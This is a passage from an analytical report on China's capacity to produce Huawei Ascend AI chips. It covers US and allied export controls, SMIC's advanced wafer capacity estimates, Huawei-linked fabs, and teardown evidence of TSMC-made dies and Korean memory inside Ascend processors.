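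The timing of China's purchases suggests stockpiling. Japan's controls took effect nine months after the American ones and the Dutch controls almost eleven, and the Dutch government then let ASML deliver some of the newly restricted scanners until the end of 2023. That December, China imported $1.1 billion of Dutch lithography equipment, about eleven times as much as a year earlier. But stockpiling doesn't explain the whole increase. ASML said its 2023 shipments to China largely filled older orders that it couldn't deliver while customers elsewhere took most of its output.

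By 2026 China's rush to buy chipmaking equipment had passed. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) puts China at about a fifth of ASML's revenue, down from more than a third in 2024. The share fell partly because ASML's sales to the rest of the world boomed.

It is much harder to determine how much of this equipment is used to make Ascend chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's network of chip factories would spend $7.3 billion on equipment in 2024, about 15% of the Chinese total and a large amount for a company that BIS had listed five years earlier. But the estimate depends on which factories belong to the network, and Huawei doesn't acknowledge owning most of them. The estimate also doesn't separate advanced tools from ordinary ones. Customs data record the type of machine and its value, but not what the buyer makes with it.

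The strictest rules depend on what the buyer makes. An NXT:1980i prints 28 nm and 7 nm wafers equally well, so the exporter and the licensing officer have to rely on what the buyer says it will make. BIS treats each building as a separate facility. SemiAnalysis reported that SMIC has two buildings in Shanghai connected by a bridge for moving wafers, and that only one of them counts as advanced. SMIC could therefore buy a tool for the unrestricted building and still use it on advanced wafers, though the layout doesn't prove that it does.

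The number of factories to watch is also growing. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, another large Shanghai foundry, at the government's direction. A plant falls under the US rules when it starts making chips with these processes, but by then it may already have bought its tools as a maker of older chips.

Other tools reached SMIC through third countries. In February 2026 the American toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million to settle charges that in 2021 and 2022 it had sent SMIC ion implanters without the required licences. Implanters shoot atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. The company had partly built the machines in Massachusetts and finished them in South Korea before shipping them to China.

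The controls have a wider gap for parts and repairs. Chinese toolmakers import lenses, valves, pumps and other components, many of which are not covered by the controls on complete machines. ASML also still maintains the scanners it has already sold in China. Scanners regularly need new light-source modules, recalibration and software updates, so a halt to servicing would gradually reduce what SMIC's existing lines can do, whereas export bans on new machines only limit how far SMIC can expand.

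### The MATCH Act

A bill before the US Congress would address several of these gaps. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act on 2 April 2026. A Senate version followed on 13 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. The tracker lists 19 Republican and nine Democratic co-sponsors.

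Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* explains that the bill, as introduced, would ban exports of DUV lithography systems to all of China and restrict five Chinese chip companies by name. A national ban would remove the need to find out what each factory makes. Putting the restrictions in a statute would also stop the Commerce Department from relaxing them during trade talks, as the department did with the Affiliates Rule.

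A US bill, H.R. 8170/S. 4281, would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they refused, BIS would have to extend US jurisdiction to all of their chipmaking tools that use American technology. FDD Action's *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026), an endorsement from a Washington advocacy group, presents this as closing the gap between American and allied rules. The deadline is meant to limit the kind of delay that let Chinese factories stock up in 2023, although suppliers could still ship many scanners in 150 days.

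The bill also covers spare parts and maintenance for machines already in China, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese news report. This may matter most for Ascend before 2030, since SMIC already has the scanners it uses. How quickly output would fall is uncertain, because SMIC could take parts from some machines to keep others running, move scanners from its 28 nm lines, or hire engineers who know the equipment.

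According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), the act could cost ASML up to $9 billion in sales. If China provides a fifth of the company's revenue, $9 billion is roughly its entire Chinese business, including older machines and servicing. The loss would depend on how much of that business the act's final text covers.

The Dutch government wants Congress to drop the bill and says that the Netherlands should decide for itself what Dutch companies export. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the bill aims to stop China from buying advanced tools from non-American suppliers, since those purchases also put US toolmakers at a disadvantage. American toolmakers therefore have a commercial interest in the bill, because under the present rules a sale that the US government forbids them to make may go to a Japanese or Dutch competitor.

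Supporters attached the bill to the annual defence authorisation, which Congress aims to pass by the end of December. But in early December Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the bill was too broad and needed changes first. IO+ reports that it may be delayed into 2027. Gallego still expects enough support in Congress for further limits on China.

### The November 2026 rule

The newest US controls concern chips rather than tools. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of AI chips in foreign data centres, and it tightens the checks that foreign foundries make on their customers. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term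 for AI.)

Chinese companies had been allowed to rent chips that they could not legally buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore train a model on Nvidia processors in Malaysia, even if it could not have brought those processors to Shanghai.

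Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, or about 220 of Nvidia's newer B300s. Separate data centres count together if their operator links them to share work.

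The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. Centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. It also adds a licence requirement for advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies this requirement by citing the risk that buyers in those countries will pass the chips on.

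None of this reduces what SMIC can make, but it will probably increase demand for Ascend, since companies that lose access to rented Nvidia chips will need another source of computing power.

The foundry provisions affect Huawei's supply directly, because Huawei reportedly obtained Ascend dies from TSMC through an intermediary in the past. Since January 2025, a foundry outside China has had to presume that any logic chip it makes at 16/14 nm or below is a restricted AI chip, unless an exception applies. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), in the Korean newspaper ETNews, lists three exceptions: the designer has US approval, the foundry itself checks that the chip is not restricted, or a packaging company on a US-approved list confirms that the finished chip has fewer transistors than a set limit, normally 30 billion.

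A large AI die would fail the transistor test. Even at half the density of TSMC's N6, a die the size of the 910C's would hold about 36 billion transistors. But a company could order several smaller dies that each appear harmless and have someone else combine them later.

Under the new rule, unless the US has approved them, some chip designers can no longer use the two shortcuts that rely on checks by foundries and packagers. This applies to designers that are based, or have an ultimate parent based, in China, Russia, another country of concern or one of the five countries that now face a licence requirement. According to the Korean report, the rule targets front companies in Southeast Asia that split a design to keep each part under the limit.

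This should make it harder for Huawei to repeat what it did with TSMC, and so leave it more dependent on SMIC. A front company could still register in a country outside the list and hide its owners. The foundry would then have to find the real parent, and its incentive to investigate thoroughly depends on the penalties it expects.

### China's own toolmakers

Instead of importing tools, China can make its own, and Chinese companies already supply many of the machines for etching, cleaning and deposition. Naura, the largest, sells a broad range of these and had revenue of nearly 30 billion yuan (about $4 billion) in 2024. AMEC, in Shanghai, specialises in etching. SiCarrier, a Shenzhen company with close ties to Huawei, was little known until March 2025, when it showed about 30 tools at a trade fair in Shanghai. It also holds a patent on quadruple patterning with DUV machines. Exhibiting a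 tool does not prove that a factory can use it at high yield, and neither SMIC nor Huawei has disclosed how many of these machines their advanced lines contain.

Chinese lithography tools lag well behind. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has worked on scanners since 2002, but its established products are for chips of about 90 nm. In 2024 China's industry ministry promoted a domestic scanner with a resolution of 65 nm and an overlay of 8 nm. That overlay error is about five times the NXT:1980i's and far too large for the cuts that N+3 requires. A more serious candidate is an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company linked to SiCarrier. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing it. The machine is designed for 28 nm chips, and SMIC hopes to reach 7 nm with it by multipatterning. Even if the test succeeds, Yuliangsheng would still have to build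 dozens of machines that run reliably day and night.

China has also built a prototype EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had finished it early that year, using some parts from older ASML machines. The report said Huawei was helping to coordinate the project. The prototype had generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

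Even the later date may be too early, judging by ASML's history. The company had its first EUV prototype in 2001, but EUV chips didn't reach the mass market until 2019. China may well be faster, because it knows that the method works, can study existing machines and has hired people who built them. The mirrors remain a particular obstacle because they must be smooth to a fraction of a nanometre, and ASML itself relies on a single German supplier, Zeiss, for them. Unless the project runs ahead of schedule, Chinese EUV machines will add few or no Ascend chips before 2030.

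### Do the controls speed up their own defeat?

ASML has warned that a blockade would backfire by speeding up the development of Chinese tools, 凤凰网 reports. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but evidence supports the warning. Before the controls, Chinese chipmakers had little reason to risk their yield on an unproven local machine. Now they have to try domestic suppliers, and a toolmaker improves its product mostly by watching it run in a customer's factory. At the end of 2025, Reuters reported that China was requiring chipmakers to use domestic tools for at least half of the equipment in new capacity.

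Huawei also lost access to the leading American chip-design software. According to Ahmad and Wagner, it built its own tools with SMIC and Chinese universities, and these were good enough for it to release several phone processors, though they do not match a full Western set.

Supporters of tighter controls reply that China was going to replace foreign tools anyway. Beijing set up its national chip investment fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a formal goal in 2015, years before the US added SMIC to the Entity List. They argue that selling China more scanners wouldn't have ended its effort to copy them, and would have given SMIC more capacity in the meantime. Reuters reports that officials relax the domestic-tool requirement for advanced production lines because local equipment isn't yet good enough, which partly supports this argument.

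Both sides are probably right, but about different machines. In etching and cleaning, Chinese toolmakers were already close to their foreign rivals, and the loss of foreign supply gave them customers and helped them catch up faster. In lithography and the most precise inspection tools, they lack accumulated skill in optics and precision engineering, which they can build only slowly even with more demand. No one can measure how much sooner a Chinese lithography scanner will arrive because of the controls, since no one knows what Chinese factories would have bought without them.

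If SMIC can't buy a scanner in 2027, it can start fewer wafers in 2028. A domestic scanner can make up for the loss only after it has passed its trials, gone into production and reached a tolerable yield, and SMIC's eight-month cycle delays the first finished chips further. So for most of the period to 2030, Ascend production will depend on the foreign scanners already in China, any more that licences or loopholes let in, and the spare parts to keep them running.

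## Capacity reports: how many advanced wafers China runs, and for whom

SMIC publishes its total capacity every quarter, but not how much of it makes 7 nm-class chips. Outsiders have to estimate that part, and their figures for the winter of 2025–26 differ by more than a factor of two.

Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that SMIC would reach 45,000 wafer starts per month by the end of the year, a figure they called conservative. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output to meet AI demand*, from February 2026, cites two unnamed people who put all of China below 20,000. UBS gives 30,000 to 50,000 for 2025, in a client note quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*. An August 2025 Financial Times report, summarised by TrendForce, says SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026 but gives no absolute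 number.

| Source | Covers | Basis | Around the end of 2025 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | SMIC, "7nm and below" | the firm's own model | 45,000 wspm | forecast: 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 |
| Nikkei Asia, February 2026 | all of China, roughly 10 nm and below | unnamed sources | under 20,000 | target: 100,000 in one to two years, 500,000 more by 2030 |
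| UBS, early 2026 | several "advanced" factories in China | "industry discussions" | 30,000–50,000 | 50,000–60,000 or more in 2026; target: 150,000–160,000 by end-2027 |

Nikkei Asia gives its figures in "wafers" without naming a period, and so does TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), which summarizes the same article. Tom's Hardware takes the figures to be monthly, which is almost certainly right, because 20,000 wafers a year wouldn't be enough for Huawei's phones alone.

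### What counts as "advanced"

The choice of process nodes explains little of the gap between 45,000 and 20,000. SMIC isn't known to make anything in volume at 10 nm, so a 10 nm cut-off covers much the same production lines as a 7 nm one. Geography makes the gap harder to explain, because the figure for all of China should be higher than the one for SMIC alone, but it is lower.

Part of the gap probably comes from comparing capacity with output. Patel and colleagues estimate how many wafers SMIC's lines can start, while Nikkei's sources described what Chinese factories were producing. JP Morgan estimates that making an Ascend processor takes eight months. If the wafer stage takes about six of those, wafers finished in February 2026 were started around August 2025. If capacity was growing by 15,000 wspm a year, the pace that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2026, SMIC would have been starting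 about 40,000 wafers a month in August. Development wafers and newly installed lines still under test might lower that figure by a few thousand, which would still leave well over 30,000.

The UBS figures are harder to compare with the other estimates because their wording is ambiguous. The note gives the "combined capacity expansion" of advanced factories as 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, "from" 30,000 to 50,000 in 2025. If these are totals for 7 nm-class lines, they agree closely with Patel and colleagues' figures in both years. Tom's Hardware also treats them as totals, but for everything at 22/28 nm and below, and concludes that SMIC's 7 nm lines must run considerably fewer wafers. Under that wider definition, the UBS figures could be compatible with Nikkei's, but the sentences Tom's Hardware quotes from UBS don't mention 22 or 28 nm.

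"Expansion" could also mean capacity added during the year. That reading fits the target better, because China would add 80,000 to 110,000 wspm over 2025 and 2026 and could reach 150,000 to 160,000 with one more year at a similar pace. If the figures are totals, China would have to add about 100,000 in 2027 to reach the target. But additions of 30,000 to 50,000 in 2025 would mean that China built about as much advanced capacity in one year as Patel and colleagues attribute to SMIC in total.

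Different definitions could therefore explain most of the gap between UBS's estimate and either of the others, but not the gap between the estimates from Nikkei's sources and from Patel and colleagues. One of those two estimates is probably wrong by a wide margin.

### What SMIC's accounts reveal

SMIC's financial reports used to disclose slightly more about its advanced production. In its results for the third quarter of 2021, SMIC (2021) split wafer revenue by technology. Its most advanced category, "FinFET/28 nm", which combined 14 nm chips with much older 28 nm ones, brought in 18.2%. Five years later, in its second-quarter results, SMIC (2026) divided revenue by region, type of service, application and wafer size, but not by process. An executive told Nikkei Asia that SMIC doesn't explicitly describe any of its factories as "advanced". The strictest US rules apply to factories that make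 advanced chips, so SMIC has good reason to avoid the label.

凤凰网's *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026) reports that SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 6.1% from the previous quarter. Utilisation rose from 93.7% to 97.3%. Smartphones brought in 14.3% of wafer revenue, down from 21.5% a year earlier. The accounts don't support the conclusion that SMIC's AI chip lines are full, or that it is moving capacity from phones to Ascend.

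SMIC calculates utilisation by dividing its factories' total wafer output by their estimated total capacity. That capacity was about 1.12 million wafers a month in 8-inch equivalents, or roughly 496,000 of the 12-inch (300 mm) wafers used for advanced chips. Advanced capacity of 60,000 wafers a month would be only 12% of the total, and 20,000 would be 4%. If every other line ran at 100%, SMIC would still report 97.3% utilisation with its advanced lines at 78% of capacity in the larger case, or at 33% in the smaller. Utilisation also counts wafers rather than working dies, so a full line has the same utilisation whether its yield is terrible or good.

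The third-quarter rise came from urgent orders. SMIC's co-CEO Zhao Haijun told analysts that these orders had made the company slow down its engineering and R&D wafers, according to Yicai's *AI拉动中芯、华虹业绩，四季度量价齐升趋势有望延续* (2026). TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026) reports that SMIC normally aims for utilisation of about 95% and keeps the remaining 5% for R&D, so 97.3% suggests that SMIC was using some of its R&D capacity to fill orders. If the delayed wafers included tests of N+3 or its successor, the delay could slow improvements in yield, but Zhao didn't say which processes were affected.

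**AI revenue.** Zhao attributed the record to unexpectedly fast growth in demand for AI-related chips. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) lists these as specialty memory, controllers and BCD (power-management) chips. An AI server needs many of these alongside its processors, and foundries make them on mature processes. The growth therefore isn't evidence that SMIC sold more Ascend dies that quarter, though it may have.

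**Smartphones.** About three-quarters of the fall in the smartphone share came from growth in SMIC's other business. 凤凰网 estimates that phone revenue was around $440 million, down about 10% from a year earlier, while total revenue grew by a third. If phone revenue had stayed level, its share would still have dropped to about 16%. The brokerage note *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评* (付 and 王, Everbright Securities, 2026) reports that SMIC moved the capacity freed by phone and consumer chips to specialty memory and BCD. This suggests that the freed capacity was on mature lines, which had probably been making parts such as phone power chips and display drivers. Kirin processors come from different lines, and SMIC doesn't disclose their volume. It also has no revenue category for data-centre chips, so it isn't clear where Ascend would appear.

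### An estimate from wafer prices

The average price of a wafer is more informative than any of these figures. SMIC earned about $1,008 per 8-inch-equivalent wafer in the third quarter, by 凤凰网's calculation. Hua Hong, which sells almost entirely mature chips, had revenue of $987 million on 1.91 million wafers, or about $517 each. SMIC must be selling something much more expensive, and advanced wafers are the obvious candidate. Their number follows from

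**a = W × (p − m) / (P − m)**

where W is the number of wafers sold, p their average price, m the price of a mature wafer and P the price of an advanced one, all in 8-inch equivalents.

SMIC sold 3.03 million wafers in the quarter. TSMC's 7 nm wafers have cost around $10,000, and the Financial Times reported that SMIC charged at least 40% more, so $14,000 per 12-inch wafer is a reasonable guess for P. A 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so P is about $6,200 per 8-inch equivalent. If SMIC's mature wafers sell for the same price as Hua Hong's, SMIC sold about 39,000 advanced 12-inch wafers a month. But SMIC makes more 28 nm and 40 nm chips than Hua Hong, and those chips sell for more. In the third quarter of 2021, when SMIC had little advanced production, its average price per wafer was already about $770. Using that as the mature price lowers the estimate to 19,000 a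 month.

SMIC's accounts are therefore compatible with either Patel and colleagues' figure or that of Nikkei's sources, depending on the price of a mature wafer. They are evidence against much higher figures, because even if advanced wafers sold for $10,000 and mature ones for Hua Hong's price, SMIC would have sold about 56,000 advanced wafers a month.

### Who shares the lines

Ascend has to compete for these wafers with other companies' chips and with Huawei's own phone processors. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) consider limited capacity a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than the ability to design them. According to Nikkei Asia, Huawei's newest phone processor, the Kirin 9030, and its latest Ascend chips both use N+3.

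Nikkei Asia reports that China's central and local governments help decide how much wafer capacity each chip designer receives, and that Huawei comes first. Next is Cambricon, an AI chip company whose revenue has grown very quickly since late 2024, followed by Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, the computer maker Sugon, and smaller designers such as Moore Threads and MetaX.

Huawei used to give phones priority within its wafer allocation. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Ascend received a fairly small share of SMIC's capacity because small phone processors made better business sense on a process with poor yields. At the higher of the two defect densities used in the production arithmetic, about 70% of phone processor dies work, compared with only 18% of 910C dies. The 950 has smaller dies than the 910C, which narrows this gap.

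Phones still need a lot of wafers. One 12-inch wafer holds about 460 phone processors of 137 mm², of which 320 to 380 work at those two defect densities. If Huawei needed 50 million phone processors a year, close to its recent phone sales in China, it would have to start 11,000 to 13,000 wafers a month for them.

If China runs fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers a month in total, phones take more than half, and at most 7,000 to 9,000 remain for all AI chips. Known Ascend production doesn't rule out a total this low. If Huawei got all the remaining wafers, it could make 1.1 to 1.4 million 910Cs a year at a 40% die yield, and the highest estimate of its total output in 2025 is about 800,000 units, some of them with TSMC dies. If China runs 45,000 wafers a month, phones would take only about a quarter, leaving SMIC plenty of capacity for Ascend and its rivals.

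### Moving capacity to Ascend

The table shows how much Huawei could gain by changing the split. It applies the 950 yields from the production arithmetic (2.4 to 3.9 million finished units a year per 10,000 wspm) to three estimates of total advanced capacity.

| Total advanced capacity | Extra 950s a year if Ascend's share rises by 10 points | Extra 950s a year if it rises by 20 points |
|---|---|---|
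| 20,000 wspm | 0.5–0.8 million | 1.0–1.6 million |
| 45,000 wspm | 1.1–1.8 million | 2.2–3.5 million |
| 60,000 wspm | 1.4–2.3 million | 2.9–4.7 million |

A change in allocation can thus matter as much as a new factory. Patel and colleagues argued that a single-digit percentage of SMIC's advanced capacity could produce more than a million Ascend dies a year. At a 40% yield, 6% of 45,000 wafer starts per month does give about a million 910-series dies a year, enough for half a million 910Cs before packaging losses.

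The table assumes that Huawei can get memory for every unit and that the reassigned lines can run N+3. Some of SMIC's advanced capacity still runs N+2, the process used for the older 910 series. Converting a line to N+3 takes time and may require better tools. Without conversion, the same 10,000 wspm would produce only 0.7 to 1.5 million 910Cs. Either way, the first extra chips would arrive about eight months after SMIC changed its schedule.

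The wafers for additional Ascend chips also have to come from other chips. Moving 10 percentage points of a 45,000-wspm total from phone processors to Ascend would leave Huawei with 17 to 20 million fewer phone processors a year, more than a third of the assumed 50 million. Each additional Ascend 950 displaces roughly 12 to 16 phone chips. Patel and colleagues think this is manageable because Oppo and Xiaomi can still have their phone chips made at TSMC, so SMIC doesn't have to supply the whole country. That helps China but not Huawei's phone business, because Huawei can't order from TSMC and its buyers would have to switch brands. Taking wafers from Cambricon or T-Head instead would replace other Chinese AI chips with Ascend chips, adding little to national computing power.

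Other Huawei chips could also take up capacity on these lines. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has used shell companies to have TSMC make its server processors and the switch chips that connect its AI systems. If they are right and the November 2026 foundry rule closes that route, SMIC would have to make these chips too, and Ascend's share of the capacity could shrink.

### Factories linked to Huawei

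Huawei could avoid some of these trade-offs by running its own factories. According to TrendForce, the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that a plant dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of that year, with two more to follow. In 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei was adding two dedicated plants, of unclear ownership, that could eventually exceed the current output of comparable SMIC lines. Estimates of that output vary, so this could mean 20,000 wafer starts per month or more than twice as many.

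Analysts piece together Huawei's network of factories from indirect evidence, usually starting with company registries. Chinese records list a firm's shareholders, directors and capital, so analysts can check whether several chip companies share a city investment fund or former Huawei managers. Such connections can link a factory to Huawei but reveal almost nothing about its machines. Owners can also hide behind other companies, and Patel and colleagues say Huawei's collection of shell companies is growing.

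Analysts can use satellite images to confirm that a chip plant exists and to estimate, from the size of the building, the gas tanks and the power supply, how large a production line would fit. The images don't show whether the cleanroom inside is empty or working. In May 2025 the Financial Times published satellite images of three chip plants built since 2022 in the Guanlan area of Shenzhen, and its sources said Huawei ran one of them to make 7 nm phone and Ascend chips.

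Tool orders are better evidence of production, because few companies spend billions on machines they don't intend to use. At an illustrative price of $200 million for the equipment to make 1,000 advanced wafers a month, the $7.3 billion that SemiAnalysis thinks the network spent on tools in 2024 would buy capacity for about 36,000 wafers a month. The true figure must be much lower, because the network also includes memory plants and older processes, and Patel and colleagues say Huawei buys some machines to take apart and copy.

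A delivered machine may sit idle if the tools that support it are missing. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhao said early in 2026 that SMIC had bought some key equipment in advance without yet having the supporting tools, and that it might not be able to form complete production lines that year. One missing inspection tool can hold up many scanners. A newer factory with no older equipment to draw on is likely to have this problem more often.

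The reported sites are at very different stages:

| Site | What reports describe | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC, Shanghai | 7 nm-class production for several years, now including N+3 | producing |
| SMIC, Beijing | engineers repeating the Shanghai approach | under way, volume unknown |
| First plant dedicated to Huawei's AI chips | start planned for late 2025 | built, according to reports; output unconfirmed |
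| Two further Huawei plants | planned to follow the first | planned or being equipped |
| PengXinWei, Shenzhen | Huawei's research base, with pilot lines | test production |
| Dongguan Guangmao, Dongguan | founded in late 2023 with support from the city and Huawei; aims for chips below 10 nm | planned |
| Hua Hong's Huali subsidiary, Shanghai | several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026 | starting up |

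Only SMIC's lines have produced advanced chips that outsiders have bought and examined. The national total would be much larger if it included the other sites, but their figures are for planned capacity.

SMIC's own figure may also leave out some new capacity. The company invested $0.96 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $1.31 billion in the third in associates, which are firms it partly owns but doesn't control. If an associate owned a chip plant, its wafers wouldn't normally count in SMIC's reported capacity. 凤凰网 notes that SMIC didn't name the recipients. Some of its associates are investment funds, so the payments don't prove that it has funded such a plant.

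### Hua Hong's 7 nm line

Hua Hong would be the second Chinese foundry to make 7 nm-class chips for outside customers. The two main accounts of its project both draw on Reuters but differ on its progress. heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* describes the group as already able to make such chips, while The Decoder's *Hua Hong becomes the second Chinese chipmaker to crack 7nm manufacturing* says its subsidiary Huali is still "preparing" to produce them in Shanghai. Both report a plan to make several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Huawei is working with Hua Hong on the technology, and the toolmaker SiCarrier has supported the research, which began in 2025.

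3,000 wafer starts a month would be enough for 0.7 to 1.2 million chips like the Ascend 950 a year at the yields assumed for SMIC. A new line will have considerably lower yields at first, even if Hua Hong uses SMIC's process. The Chinese chip designer Biren intends to use the line, and the wafers aren't meant for Ascend, so Huawei would benefit mostly because SMIC would have one less customer to serve.

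Hua Hong's accounts are a poor guide to its 7 nm line, as SMIC's are to Ascend production. Its monthly capacity rose from 508,000 to 636,000 8-inch equivalents between the second and third quarters of 2026, but at least part of that increase came from the listed company taking over one of Huali's existing businesses. Its utilisation rate of 102.9% covers all its factories, most of which make power chips, microcontrollers and other mature products.

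### Can China reach its targets?

The official targets are far above any estimate of present capacity. Nikkei's sources gave a target of 100,000 advanced wafers a month by early 2027 or early 2028, and one of them said the goal was to add a further 500,000 by 2030. Some reports shorten this to "half a million by 2030", which understates the goal by about 100,000. UBS, citing "industry discussions", reported a target of 150,000 to 160,000 by the end of 2027. Patel and colleagues forecast, as distinct from these targets, 80,000 for SMIC in 2027, excluding Huawei's own factories and Hua Hong.

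SMIC's recent growth is a useful check on forecasts of its advanced capacity. Zhao expected the company to add about 40,000 12-inch-equivalent wafers a month during 2026, across all its processes. It added about 17,000 of them in the second and third quarters together. The extra 15,000 advanced wafers a month that Patel and colleagues forecast for the year would take up less than half of the planned expansion, which is plausible. Going from 20,000 to 100,000 in two years would require adding 40,000 each year. Even if SMIC repeated its planned 2026 expansion the following year, that would leave nothing for the power and memory chips its customers also want. TrendForce reports that BCD lines are booked until the end of 2027, and Zhao has talked of buying more tools for mature chips.

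But if SMIC is already at 45,000 wspm, 100,000 by early 2028 looks much less far-fetched. That would require another 55,000 wspm, and the Huawei-linked plants and Hua Hong could supply part of it. If each scanner handles 2,000 to 3,000 wafers a month, the expansion would need roughly 18 to 28 more immersion machines. China could probably take that many from those it bought for older chips, though it would lose some 28 nm production. Etching, deposition and inspection tools could delay the expansion for longer, as Zhao's unfinished lines suggest.

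The 2030 target is much larger. Adding another 500,000 wspm would require about 170 to 250 immersion scanners, while ASML sold around 130 worldwide in 2024. China could meet the target only if foreign suppliers sold it far more machines than current rules are likely to allow, or if its own scanners, which SMIC is still testing, entered mass production almost immediately.

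## Teardowns and shipment records: foreign dies and memory inside Ascend chips

Many of the Ascend chips that Huawei sold in 2024 and 2025 contained compute dies made by TSMC in Taiwan rather than by SMIC, and nearly all of them used South Korean memory. Huawei had stockpiled both. The evidence comes from laboratories that cut the chips open and from estimates of what foreign suppliers shipped to China.

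### What the laboratories found

In October 2024 TechInsights took apart at least one Huawei accelerator and found that TSMC had made the 910B die inside, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). A year later, Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had opened "multiple samples" of the 910C and concluded that TSMC had made the compute dies. The memory was HBM2E, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory, made by Samsung in one sample and SK Hynix in another.

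To identify a die's maker, a laboratory removes the packaging and photographs the die under a microscope. Dies often carry a logo or part number, but a customer can leave these off, so the laboratory also examines the die's structure, which is much harder to disguise. It slices through the die, measures the fins, gates and wires with an electron microscope, and compares them with chips from known makers. One measurement is rarely enough, since the finest wires are about 40 nm apart on both SMIC's N+2 and TSMC's 7 nm process. But two foundries hardly ever build a transistor from the same shapes and materials, so the full set of measurements usually identifies the foundry. Memory is easier to identify because Samsung and SK Hynix each design their own dies, and the laboratory can recognize the maker from the layout.

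TSMC told Bloomberg that the dies in the 910C appeared to be the ones TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that it had stopped making them at that time. This fits a stockpile better than a continuing supply, though the structure of the dies can't confirm when TSMC made them.

A few samples can't show what share of Ascend dies SMIC made. If SMIC made a share s of all units and a laboratory opens n units at random, the chance of finding no SMIC die is (1 − s)ⁿ. If SMIC made half of all units, the chance that two samples both have TSMC dies is 25%, and it takes five samples to bring the chance of finding only TSMC dies below 5%. The samples also weren't random, since a laboratory opens whatever it can buy, and units from one seller may come from the same batch. TechInsights (2025) had finished its first analyses of the 910C by 25 August 2025, so these samples are no evidence about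 chips from the end of that year.

Later samples may be harder to get. Days after the 910C findings came out, China's commerce ministry put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity list", which bars people and companies in China from doing business with the firm.

### The dies from TSMC

TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020, when the US rule on foreign foundries took full effect. Huawei got around the rule through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that was not yet on the Entity List. Reuters' sources, cited by TechSpot, said Huawei gave its design to Sophgo, which passed it to TSMC. In a 2026 letter, the House Select Committee on China says that Sophgo ordered about $500 million of wafers as if the product were its own, and that Huawei obtained the dies in 2023 and 2024.

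A foundry often doesn't know where its chips end up. TSMC, for example, makes phone chips for Qualcomm and MediaTek, which then sell them to companies such as Xiaomi (Taipei Times, 2025). But a foundry does see a chip's layout, and few products other than AI processors need a 7 nm die of 665 mm².

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that more than 2.9 million dies reached Huawei. PhoneArena's *Huawei’s chip workaround could cost Apple’s chipmaker over $1 billion* repeats two figures, "more than 2 million" and nearly three million. The House committee's value for the order, $500 million, is compatible with both. At about $10,000 per wafer, that buys 50,000 wafers, which have room for 4 million dies of this size. The yield would be 73% if 2.9 million dies worked and 50% if 2 million did. Either is plausible for a process that TSMC had run since 2018. However, this is not an independent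 check on the SemiAnalysis estimate, because the committee took its $500 million figure from the same firm.

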